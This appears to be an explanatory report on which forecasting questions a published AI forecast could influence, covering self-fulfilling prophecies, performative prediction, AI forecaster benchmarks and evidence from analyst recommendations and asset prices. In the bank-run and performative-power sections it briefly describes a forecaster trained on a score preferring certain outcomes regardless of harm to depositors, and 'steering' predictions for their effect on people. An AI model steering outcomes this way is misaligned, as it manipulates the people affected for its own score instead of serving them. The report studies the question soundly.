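# Which real-world forecasting questions a published AI forecast could influence

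## How can a published forecast change the event it predicts?

A published forecast can change the event it predicts when people who can influence that event see the forecast in time and act on it. A newspaper that puts the chance of a run on a bank at 90% may cause the run by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money. A navigation app that directs thousands of drivers to the fastest road can jam it. A rainfall forecast does not affect the rain. The *exposure* of a question is how far a published forecast could change its outcome. Many of the questions that forecasters take on, including those about share prices, elections, court rulings and epidemics, are less exposed than the bank run but more exposed than the rainfall. An *insulated question* is one whose outcome stays practically the same whatever forecast anyone publishes.

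Social scientists have studied this problem since the 1940s. It has become more pressing because AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters and can estimate probabilities for questions on almost any subject within minutes.

### Questions, odds and scores

Scoring forecasts requires a *resolvable question*, meaning a question about the future with a stated deadline and a rule for deciding which answer was right. One example, from *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), is whether Scotland will declare independence from the UK by the end of October. The *resolution source* is the page, dataset, person or vote that decides the answer.

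A weak resolution source can make a good forecasting question hard to settle. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a commercial AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a 7% chance, partly on the grounds that the country does not routinely count colds, so even a real fall might be hard to demonstrate. A skilled human forecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

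A single outcome can't show whether a 7% probability forecast was right or wrong. Colds could halve even if 7% was the right probability. Only a long run of forecasts can show whether events given a 7% chance happen about 7% of the time.

Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket instead produce probabilities through trading. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People read a price of 63 cents as a 63% chance, because a trader who believed the chance was higher would expect to profit by buying, and the buying would push the price up. This reading is a fair approximation. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened,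 although some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias.

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

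Forecasters get the best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.25 by reporting 90%. This calculation assumes that the report doesn't affect the event.

### From Merton's bank to performative prediction

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) quotes his definition, in which "a false definition of the situation" prompts new behavior that makes the false idea true. Merton illustrated this with an invented bank in 1932, which was sound until its depositors came to believe otherwise and withdrew their money. He applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination.

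Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to start out false. A looser definition is more practical for forecasts, since nobody can say whether "60%" was false when it was published. A *self-fulfilling forecast* makes the predicted outcome more likely by being published, and a *self-defeating forecast* makes it less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors then withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. In the second, a model flags a patient as likely to return to hospital soon after discharge, which prompts follow-up care that keeps the patient at home.

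In separate 1954 papers, Herbert Simon and the team of Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani concluded that a public forecast can in principle be accurate even if people react to it, provided that their reactions vary smoothly with the number they read. Simon considered election forecasts, which may draw voters toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser. Grunberg and Modigliani considered public predictions of prices.

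A graph can show the published forecast on the horizontal axis, from 0% to 100%, and the probability of the event after people have reacted to the forecast on the vertical axis. A forecast is accurate wherever the curve meets the diagonal, because the two numbers are equal there. The curve can't start below 0% or end above 100%, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Each meeting point is a *fixed point*, a forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

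Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of readmission if the hospital does nothing extra, and each percentage point of forecast risk leads to enough follow-up care to lower the actual risk by half a point. If the published forecast is 60%, the risk falls to 30% and the forecast looks badly wrong. If it is 40%, the risk falls by 20 points to 40% and the forecast is accurate. The *response slope* is the number of points by which the outcome's probability moves per point of published forecast, in this case −0.5. A forecast is self-fulfilling if the slope is positive and self-defeating if it is negative. On a question insulated from the forecast's influence, the slope is practically zero. Its steepness depends on who sees the forecast, how long they have to act and how strongly they would respond.

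If the curve has a break, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose the hospital steps in only when the forecast exceeds 50%, and stepping in cuts the risk from 80% to 20%. Any forecast up to 50% leaves the risk at 80%, and any higher forecast lowers it to 20%, so no forecast is accurate. Even when the curve has no breaks, the 1954 result shows only that an accurate forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster has to know how people will react, which is often the hardest thing to know.

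Machine learning researchers took up the problem much later, in 2020, when Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced *performative prediction*, the research term for prediction that changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the adjective comes from the philosophy of language, in which saying "I apologize" is performing the apology. In the standard setting, an organization trains a model on past data and uses it, and the people it affects respond. Their responses change the data, so the model becomes outdated. For example, a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who look risky makes them more likely to default.

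Kehrenberg and colleagues distinguish two goals for such a model. A *stable* model, the counterpart of a fixed point, is the best one for the data that its own use produces. An *optimal* model has the lowest error of any model when each is judged on the data that its own use produces. The two can differ because a model may lower its error by making the world easier to predict.

Much of this literature is about institutions that act on their own models, but when a forecast is published, people the forecaster doesn't employ or know may also react to it.

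### One bank, three accurate forecasts

The graph guarantees at least one fixed point, and there may be several. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show this with a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank. Readers use the number to decide whether to withdraw their money. If *p* is the published probability, the chance of a run after readers react is

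*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The formula is invented for illustration, and gives these results:

| Published chance of a run | Chance once readers have reacted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would each be accurate if published, for the same bank on the same day, because a low forecast keeps depositors calm and a high one alarms them. The tipping point is 60%. If the newspaper publishes 55%, the chance of a run becomes about 54%. If it then publishes 54% and keeps correcting in this way, its forecasts will fall towards 10%, whereas if it starts at 65%, they will rise towards 90%.

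So the newspaper can't use accuracy alone to choose which of the three forecasts to publish, though the choice would matter a great deal to the depositors. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 at 10% or 90% and 0.24 at 60%. A forecaster trained on that score therefore has a reason to prefer the more certain outcomes, regardless of which is better for the depositors.

More than one forecast can be accurate only if people react strongly to what is published. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if the outcome always moves by less than the forecast does, there is exactly one fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. In the bank example, the slope at 60% is about 1.2, so near that point, each one-point change in the newspaper's forecast leads readers to shift the actual probability by about 1.2 points.

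### AI forecasters in late 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The one Alexander tried spent five minutes on the common cold, cited 212 sources and cost $8. The human benchmark is the *superforecaster*, psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for someone with an exceptional forecasting record.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, presents the newest comparison, from the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

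ForecastBench, an ongoing test by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. It uses a rescaled Brier score on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters (a Brier score of roughly 0.097), 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people. In July the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It also warned that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

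A forecast that repeats a public price gives readers little new to react to, and it is also weak evidence of skill. For questions taken from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows entrants the current price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the argument. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August and found none that reliably beat the price, not even the superforecasters.

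Some systems seem to add information that market prices lack. According to Flahavan in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level*, the hedge fund Bridgewater has built a forecaster that is less accurate than liquid markets on its own, but combining its forecasts with the market price is more accurate than using the price alone.

In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that ordinary chatbots are about six months behind the specialized systems. Alexander thought AI forecasters were weaker on conditional questions ("if this party wins, what happens to the stock market?") and on questions about AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

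Many of the known customers for AI forecasts are in finance. South Park Commons, which backs the startup Preseen, lists pilots at a financial data and media company, some of the largest hedge funds and a major asset manager. The public may never see the forecasts these clients buy, but Preseen also publishes some. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with Preseen, links to its public forecasts on whether the NASDAQ stock index will fall at least 65% from its peak by the end of 2030, who will win a US Senate race in Michigan, and whether the Golden State Valkyries will win the 2026 women's basketball finals. Investors who read the first forecast can sell shares and voters who read the second can stay at home, but it is harder to see how a reader of the third could affect the result.

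### Publishing, betting and acting in private

An unpublished forecast can also affect events, but only through what its owner does with it. For example, a fund's AI might privately predict that a company will default. If the fund then sells the company's bonds, their price falls, borrowing becomes more expensive for the company, and default becomes more likely.

Forecasts can also affect events through betting. One startup founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that it couldn't do so again because it had already taken the easy money. Trades like these move prices towards the AI's estimates. Betting also gives people a stake in the result, and Astral Codex Ten mentions bettors who threatened journalists into covering up information that would have lost the bettors money. Such threats can change what the public learns or how a question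 resolves, even if nobody has read a forecast.

These routes can combine. Once a bet has moved a market price, the price is itself a published forecast, and people who know nothing of the bettor may act on it. The effect of publication is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if the forecast had been kept secret until the deadline. In that case, the fund would still have sold its bonds, but the newspaper's depositors would have had no forecast to react to.

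## What makes one question more exposed to forecasts than another?

Reach, lead time and outcome elasticity are better guides to a question's exposure than the size of the forecast's audience. Audience size is a poor guide because a forecast about an executive's next speech, for example, may change what happens even if the executive is its only reader.

### Reach

*Reach* (*r*) is the share of the people determining the outcome who see the forecast. If three of the twelve jurors in a trial have read a forecast of the verdict, reach is 0.25, however many other people have read it. People with more say in the outcome should count for more. When a chief executive decides alone, reach is 1 if he or she has seen the forecast and 0 otherwise.

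*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry about a forecast's reach to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928, twenty years before Merton's essay, Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with theory and statistics alone, because any authoritative and widely read forecast would change the economic activity it predicted.

A forecast can also reach people indirectly. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) points out that a supply chain analyst can see a market's probability in a news story without visiting the market or knowing what a prediction market is.

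### Lead time

*Lead time* (*t*) is the time left to act after publication, measured as the share of readers who can still act. If 30% of an election forecast's readers have already voted, *t* is at most 0.7.

Experiments in schools provide some evidence that early predictions have more effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* reviews studies in which researchers told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had unusual potential. The effect was greatest in the studies where teachers heard this at the beginning of the school year. In those studies, 63% of the chosen pupils later scored above the median of the other pupils on an IQ test. The teachers had months to act on the prediction, but they probably also knew too little about the pupils to doubt it.

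A short deadline makes a question less exposed to forecasts when a crowd decides the outcome. People have to notice the forecast, decide what to do and act, for example by travelling to a polling station, and few can do all that in the hour before the polls close. But a short deadline gives no such protection when one person decides the outcome, because a speaker can add a word, or a trader can place an order, in seconds. It may even increase the exposure, since nobody else has time to undo what that person does.

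On January 7, 2026, traders on Kalshi were betting on whether a White House press briefing would last more than 65 minutes. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt ended it abruptly after 64 minutes and 24 seconds, and the price of the "less than 65 minutes" contract jumped from 2% to 100%. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives a good reason to doubt that she did this to win a bet, since the market could have paid her only about $4,000. Whatever her motive, one person's decision was enough to bring about an outcome that traders had given a 2% chance.

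When a question's deadline is distant, everyone has time to react to a forecast, but other events over those years can outweigh the reaction. A forecast about 2040 can have a lead time close to 1 and still have little influence.

### Outcome elasticity

*Outcome elasticity* (*e*) is how many points the outcome's probability would move for each point of change in the forecast if everyone concerned saw the forecast in time. It depends on conditions set out in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023). Someone has to find the prediction credible and then act on it, and that action has to affect the outcome. If any of these conditions fails, elasticity is zero. For example, a commuter may believe a forecast of delays but be unable to act on it because they have no other way to get to work.

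People may find a forecast credible for reasons other than a good track record. King and Mertens also list wishful thinking, herd instinct and the availability of a prediction when someone needs one. Some organizations build predictions into a procedure, so nobody has to be persuaded each time. For example, an online shop's software may show an advertisement to every customer it predicts will be interested.

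A question's sensitivity to forecasts depends partly on how close the outcome is to tipping. Suppose a forecast adds half a point to a candidate's margin, and final margins follow a bell curve around the polls with a standard deviation of three points. In a tied race, the extra half point raises the candidate's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. For a candidate ten points ahead, it adds only about 0.02 percentage points, because victory is already almost certain. Voters react equally strongly in both races, but the effect on the chance of winning is hundreds of times larger in the tied race.

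### Putting the three together

Multiplying the three quantities gives a rough estimate of the response slope, α:

α ≈ *r* × *t* × *e*

The numbers in these two cases are hypothetical:

| Question | *r* | *t* | *e* | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this candidate win the national election? | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.009 |
| Will this speaker say a certain word tonight? | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If one voter in five sees an election forecast and nine in ten of those can still vote, but few would change their behavior because of it, raising the published forecast from 40% to 60% raises the candidate's chance of winning by 0.18 points. The same change in a forecast of whether a speaker will make a particular remark raises the chance of the remark by 18 points if the speaker sees the odds, has time to act and is inclined to follow them. Coinbase's chief executive did something similar when he read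 out a list of words that people had bet on.

The slope also determines how easily a forecaster can find the fixed point by repeatedly correcting the published number, as the newspaper did in the bank example. If the slope is constant, each correction multiplies the remaining error by α. In the election, one correction removes more than 99% of the error. For the remark, each correction removes only a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 corrections to remove 90% of the original error.

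### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is an approximation because it assumes that each extra percentage point in the forecast has the same effect, which is false if people act only above some threshold. The hospital, for example, steps in only when the forecast exceeds 50%. Raising the forecast from 10% to 49% changes nothing, but raising it from 49% to 51% cuts the risk from 80% to 20%, so an average slope would be wrong for both changes.

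The formula also leaves out people who never see the forecast but copy those who do. If each person who acts prompts an average of 0.8 others to act, and each of them prompts 0.8 more, the total response is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 times the direct one, so a slope of 0.1 becomes 0.5. Bank runs grow this way, because each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more nervous. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because a depositor loses little by withdrawing needlessly but may lose everything by staying too long.

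The evidence suggests that copying has a strong but limited effect. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* describes a music website where researchers secretly reversed the popularity rankings. Users downloaded more of the least popular songs and fewer of the most popular ones, but over time the very best songs climbed back up. In the United States in the 1920s, state deposit insurance roughly halved the number of banks that suspended withdrawals because of runs. Yet runs caused only a small share of suspensions, and there is little evidence that they often destroyed solvent banks. Large depositors knew more about banks' finances and kept their money in sound ones.

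Reactions can also offset one another, so a slope near zero doesn't show that nobody reacted. King and Mertens discuss software that predicts where crime will be high so that police can send extra patrols there. The patrols may deter crime, which makes the forecast less accurate, but they also record more of the crime that remains, which makes it look more accurate. If the two effects were equal, the recorded crime rate would have a slope of zero even though the forecast had changed both policing and crime.

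### When forecasts defeat themselves

Reach and lead time are shares and can't be negative, so α is negative only when outcome elasticity is. Elasticity is negative when people's reactions work against the predicted outcome. A hospital's follow-up care has this effect, and supporters of a candidate who looks safe may have it too if they stay at home.

Whether a forecast makes its predicted outcome more or less likely can depend on who reads it. A forecast that a company will fail makes failure more likely if it leads lenders to demand their money back, but less likely if it leads a government to rescue the company.

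With a steep negative slope, repeatedly correcting a forecast can make it less accurate. Suppose a traffic app publishes the chance of a jam on a certain road. The only accurate forecast is 50%. Each point above that lowers the actual chance by 1.5 points, and each point below raises it by as much. If the app publishes 60%, enough drivers stay away to cut the chance to 35%. If it then publishes 35%, so many return that the chance rises to 72.5%. Publishing 72.5% brings it down to about 16%, so each correction takes the app further from 50%.

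### When several AIs give the same forecast

An AI forecast can reach many people even if they consult different systems, as long as those systems give similar numbers. When Astral Codex Ten put the question about colds to two AI forecasters, FutureSearch's gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%. If three AIs each reach a different tenth of the electorate with nearly the same number, the reach of that number is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

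Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar different models' errors are. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now well behind the best models, for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 1 is the maximum. It was 0.78 after he removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

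Averaging forecasts helps much less when the errors are so similar. By the usual formula, *n* forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro's figure is 1.3, which by this formula is the most that any number of such models could reach.

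Some of the correlation, however, comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters independently give an event a sensible 10% chance and it happens, both have an error of −0.9. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering the same questions. The gap between AI and human diversity may therefore be smaller than it looks.

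Spiro also tested whether the models' views had spread to human forecasters. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from shortly before the launch with those from February 2023 onward. The community had moved slightly towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20). But the later forecasts and the models' answers were both closer to the truth than the earlier forecasts. After Spiro allowed for this, the community had moved by only 0.023 points for each point of difference from the models, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

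This is weak evidence that AI forecasts don't spread. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its margin of error includes effects three times as large. Spiro also collected the models' answers in 2025, so nobody on Metaculus could have read them in early 2023, and the test could detect only the influence of earlier chatbots that happened to give similar answers.

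AI forecasts may also influence one another. Lu and Zhang (2026) show in *The Corroboration Illusion* that news articles can shift AI forecasts, so a forecast reported in the news can affect the next system's forecast.

### Performative power

Machine learning researchers have developed related measures for institutions that use predictive models. One is *sensitivity*, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe as a limit on how far people's data can shift for a given change in the model. Sensitivity is zero if the model has no effect on people. Unlike α, it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish self-fulfilling predictions from self-defeating ones.

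Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, instead measure how much a firm can change the people who use its service. Take a video platform that could change its recommendations. For each possible change, compare how long each viewer would spend on, say, political videos with how long they spend now, and average the differences over all viewers. The platform's *performative power* is the largest average that any available change could produce:

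*P* = max over *f* of (1/*N*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*))]

Here *f* is a possible change, *N* is the number of viewers, *z*(*u*) is viewer *u*'s current behavior, *z*<sub>*f*</sub>(*u*) is their behavior after the change, and "dist" is the difference between the two. The sum runs over all viewers, and E is the expected value. In search advertising, Hardt and colleagues used an existing estimate of how an ad's position affects clicks to estimate that this power is at least 0.0048 clicks per ad view, an increase of about 21% over the baseline.

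They also prove that performative power limits how much a firm can gain by *steering*, which means choosing predictions partly for their effect on people, not only for their accuracy. A firm with little performative power can do almost no better than learn from the data it has.

A firm's performative power can differ widely from a particular question's exposure to the firm's forecasts. Suppose 10,000 people read the odds that a speaker will say a certain word, and only the speaker reacts. The average effect on readers is tiny, but the forecast may determine whether the speaker says the word.

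In the theoretical model of performative power, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering interchangeable services can have none, because customers can switch. Competition between AI forecasters should therefore limit the power of each. But switching does little to protect readers if all the leading systems publish nearly the same number.

### Does anyone act on public forecasts?

Even a forecast that reaches the right people in time has no effect if they ignore it, and there is good reason to think they usually do. In the Asterisk article, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes that the site has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". Kalshi's weekly markets on Covid-19 cases and vaccinations, launched in 2021, attracted an average of only $8,000 each, and no hospital system or public health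 agency seems to have adopted them.

One analysis of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket classified 6,797 as potentially useful. Many were accurate but apparently ignored, or added nothing to what people already knew. For example, among markets that could help readers interpret the news, 85% of the money was on US interest rates, which professional economists and futures markets already forecast. In January 2026, Astral Codex Ten similarly complained that articles about the protests in Iran didn't mention Polymarket's 20% chance that the country's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month.

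Markets that track risks such as wars are an exception. Asterisk finds real demand for them, partly because the news media increasingly cite them, and names energy traders and shipping companies as likely beneficiaries during the 2026 Iran war. The author also canceled a trip in February 2020 after learning about Covid-19 from Metaculus.

The sceptical case rests mainly on the lack of visible adoption of forecasts. Nobody in these accounts compared decisions made with and without a forecast, and an official who changed a plan slightly because of one might leave no trace. The sceptical case also concerns institutions, whereas a forecast could influence a question that one person can settle if just that person pays attention to it.

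AI forecasts might be harder to ignore than human ones. Traders and tournament forecasters are rewarded for accuracy, so they have little reason to explain themselves, but an AI can show its sources and reasoning for every number. Astral Codex Ten adds that people who find "11%" absurdly precise when a human says it may accept it from a machine, and that a well-known AI brand could gain a level of trust that few human forecasters have. People may also get forecasts without looking for them. Asterisk notes that chatbots already make implicit forecasts whenever someone asks about the risks of a business plan or whether a tariff will survive in court. The Asterisk article's author runs FutureSearch, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

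Alexander doubts that AI forecasts will change policy much, since people already ignore both experts and the chatbots on their phones. For example, he himself asked both AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a goal that was taking much of his movement's money and energy. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably outside their expertise and did not give up hope.

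Putting cheap forecasts inside popular chatbots will almost certainly increase their reach. It is much less clear whether it will also increase elasticity, because readers can understand a forecast's reasoning and still reject it.

### How the main kinds of question compare

These ratings are rough judgments, and individual questions can differ greatly from others of their kind.

| Kind of question | Reach | Lead time | Outcome elasticity | Likely sign of α |
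|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a share or other asset | High among professional traders | Seconds are enough | Low in large markets, higher in small ones | Mostly positive |
| National election | Low to moderate | Falls as people vote | Very low, except in close races | Either |
| Decision by a central bank, government or company | High if staff follow forecasts | Usually days or months | Low to moderate, since officials have their own information | Either |
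| Remark or small act by one person | High if that person follows the odds | Seconds are enough | Potentially very high | Either |
| Count or vote that readers can add to, such as downloads | Moderate | Minutes are often enough | High for small totals, low for large ones | Mostly positive |
| AI progress, such as a benchmark record | High among a few leading companies | Usually months | Low to moderate | Either |
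| Preventable harm, such as an outbreak | High if the warning reaches the authorities | Sufficient only if the warning is early | High if prevention works | Mostly negative |
| Rainfall, earthquakes and outcomes already fixed | None | Irrelevant | Practically zero | Practically zero |

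## Do published forecasts and recommendations move asset prices?

Published recommendations move share prices, but most move them too little to notice. The effect is largest for small companies' shares, and much of it often fades within weeks.

Asset prices differ from most forecast outcomes because readers can change them directly by trading. If people read that a company will probably do well and buy its shares, their buying pushes up the price, even if nothing about the company changes. The higher price can then change the answer to a question such as "Will the shares close above $50 on Friday?" Some people also trade to move a price that settles a bet, and some managers and officials act on prices, but readers can change the answer without either.

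### New information and attention

A recommendation can move a price by giving traders new information. If an analyst reveals that a company's main factory is half empty, the shares should fall and stay down. A recommendation that contains nothing new can still raise a price by drawing attention to a share, which leads many people to buy it at once. That rise should fade after they finish buying and better-informed traders sell.

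A forecasting question about an asset's price depends on the price at the deadline. If the question resolves tomorrow, even a temporary rise counts in full. But a lasting fall may not affect a question that resolves at the end of the year. If the company would have revealed the half-empty factory in next month's results anyway, the analyst only made the price fall sooner, and the year-end price is the same. Researchers can see the price after publication, but they have to estimate what it would have been without the publication.

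### Analysts' recommendations

Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, studied new buy and sell recommendations from major US brokerage firms. Stock prices reacted strongly at once, even though few of the recommendations coincided with public news or revealed new facts. Prices then rose another 2.4% in a short-lived drift after buy recommendations and fell another 9.1% over six months after sell recommendations.

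If the recommendations had only attracted attention, prices should have drifted back to their earlier levels, so the analysts had probably judged the companies well. If so, some of the shares would have fallen even without publication, and publication did not cause the whole drop.

Analysts also tend to publish when a company is already in the news, which makes them look more influential than they are. Loh and Stulz (2010), in *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?*, examined 154,134 changes of recommendation on US shares from 1994 to 2006. After a downgrade of one step, such as from "buy" to "hold", the price fell over two days by an average of 3.55% relative to similar companies. They then removed the downgrades that other news might explain:

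| One-step downgrades included | Average two-day price change |
|---|---|
| All | −3.55% |
| Excluding those near earnings announcements | −2.98% |
| Also excluding those near companies' own earnings guidance | −1.91% |
| Also excluding days when several analysts issued recommendations | −1.56% |

More than half of the apparent effect disappears. The last exclusion may remove too much, because analysts sometimes follow one another, and a downgrade that prompts others is especially influential.

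Loh and Stulz also measured how often a single recommendation visibly moves a share price. They counted an upgrade or downgrade as influential if the price moved in the recommended direction by more than about twice its usual two-day fluctuation. Only 11.7% of upgrades and downgrades met this test, some of them by chance. If price changes followed a bell curve, about 2.5% of all upgrades and downgrades would meet it by chance alone. About one analyst in four never made an influential change.

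Who publishes a recommendation can matter as much as what it contains. When Meredith Whitney downgraded Citigroup on November 1, 2007, its shares fell 6.9%, although other analysts had published similar downgrades in the preceding weeks. Across the whole sample, a recommendation change was 3.8 percentage points more likely to be influential if the analyst was on *Institutional Investor*'s annual list of stars, and 2.7 points more likely if it moved away from the average view. Changes were less likely to be influential for companies that were large or followed by many analysts. By analogy, an AI forecast close to the consensus should have little effect, but one that departs from it and comes from a trusted system could have much more.

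### Television picks and old news

Television provides a cleaner test of attention. On the US show *Mad Money*, the former hedge fund manager Jim Cramer recommends shares. In *Market Madness?*, Engelberg, Sasseville and Williams (2009) collected 391 of his first-time buy recommendations from November 2005 to June 2006. The show aired at 6 p.m., after the stock exchange closed, so they could compare the last price before the show with the first price the next morning.

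The 331 shares with enough data rose overnight by an average of 3.38% more than those of similar companies. The difference was 6.69% for the smallest fifth of companies and 0.67% for the largest fifth. In after-hours trading, prices jumped during the hour of the broadcast. They hadn't moved while Cramer was taping the show, so other news probably wasn't responsible.

The rise was larger when more wealthy households were watching. An extra 34,000 or so of them, on top of an average of 141,000, added more than 0.8 percentage points. The number of low-income households watching made no detectable difference, presumably because they own few shares. The total number of viewers would therefore be a poor measure of influence on prices.

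Most of the rise was temporary when Cramer's recommendation was the only news about the company. Those shares were up 3.8% at first, but only 1.1% after 50 trading days. The version of the paper published in 2012 describes this reversal as taking place over the next few months. Shares of companies with other news were up 2.0% after a day and 2.7% after 50 days. Engelberg and colleagues also found little evidence that Cramer could pick good shares.

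Professional traders helped bring prices back down by short selling, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The volume of short selling rose by about two-thirds on the day after a recommendation. But borrowing the shares also became more expensive, especially for those whose prices had jumped most, and this limited how much of the rise the traders could reverse.

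Old news can have an even larger effect. In May 1998, *The New York Times* ran a favorable front-page article about the cancer drug company EntreMed. The journal *Nature* had published the same information five months earlier, and the economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev made the case famous in 2001. According to Strickland, who covered the story for the trade publication BioWorld, EntreMed's shares closed at $12.06 on the Friday before the article, opened at $85 on the Monday and closed that day at $51.81. The company had only 12.3 million shares, so demand was large compared with the supply. On Friday, a forecaster would have given the shares almost no chance of closing above $20 on Monday.

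### From a price move to a probability

A simple model can convert a price move into a change in the probability of a threshold question. Suppose that a share's price changes follow a bell curve and are as likely to be up as down. The chance that it will close above the threshold is then

*P* = Φ((*d* + *m*) / (σ√*T*))

Here *d* is how far the current price is above the threshold (negative if below), and *m* is how much publication raises the price, both in percent. σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily price changes, and *T* is the number of trading days left. Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve.

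The next table uses the overnight effects of *Mad Money*, 0.67% for the largest companies and 6.69% for the smallest, with assumed daily standard deviations of 2% and 4%. The question is assumed to resolve at the next day's close, before the effect fades.

| Threshold | Chance for a large company, without → with the recommendation | Chance for a small company, without → with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
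| At the current price | 50% → 63% | 50% → 95% |
| 5% above it | 0.6% → 1.5% | 11% → 66% |
| 10% above it | About 0% → about 0% | 0.6% → 20% |

For the large company, the recommendation raises the probability by 13 percentage points if the threshold is at the current price, but by less than 1 point if it is 5% higher. The effect on the small company's question is much larger. Its price fluctuates twice as much, which makes a given price change matter less, but the recommendation moves the price ten times as far. Thinly traded shares move further because it takes less buying to use up the shares on offer at the current price.

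Exposure also falls as the deadline gets further away. A recommendation with no other news raised prices by 3.8% at first, but the gain shrank to 1.1% after 50 trading days. If the daily standard deviation is 3% and the threshold is the price just before the recommendation, the chance of closing above it rises from 50% to 90% for the next day, but only to 52% for 50 trading days later. Most of this difference comes from ordinary price fluctuations, which build up over time. Even if the full 3.8% gain had lasted, the chance after 50 days would have been only 57%.

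These figures describe the effect of an enthusiastic "buy", not of a published probability, so they don't give the response slope, which depends on how far the price moves when the forecast changes. Suppose that raising a published forecast from 50% to 70% pushed a large company's shares up by 0.1%. If the question resolved the next day and its threshold were the current price, this would add about 2 points to the chance of a yes, a slope of 0.1 (2 points divided by 20). If the deadline were 50 trading days away, the slope would be about 0.014, even if the price increase lasted.

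### The Citrini essay

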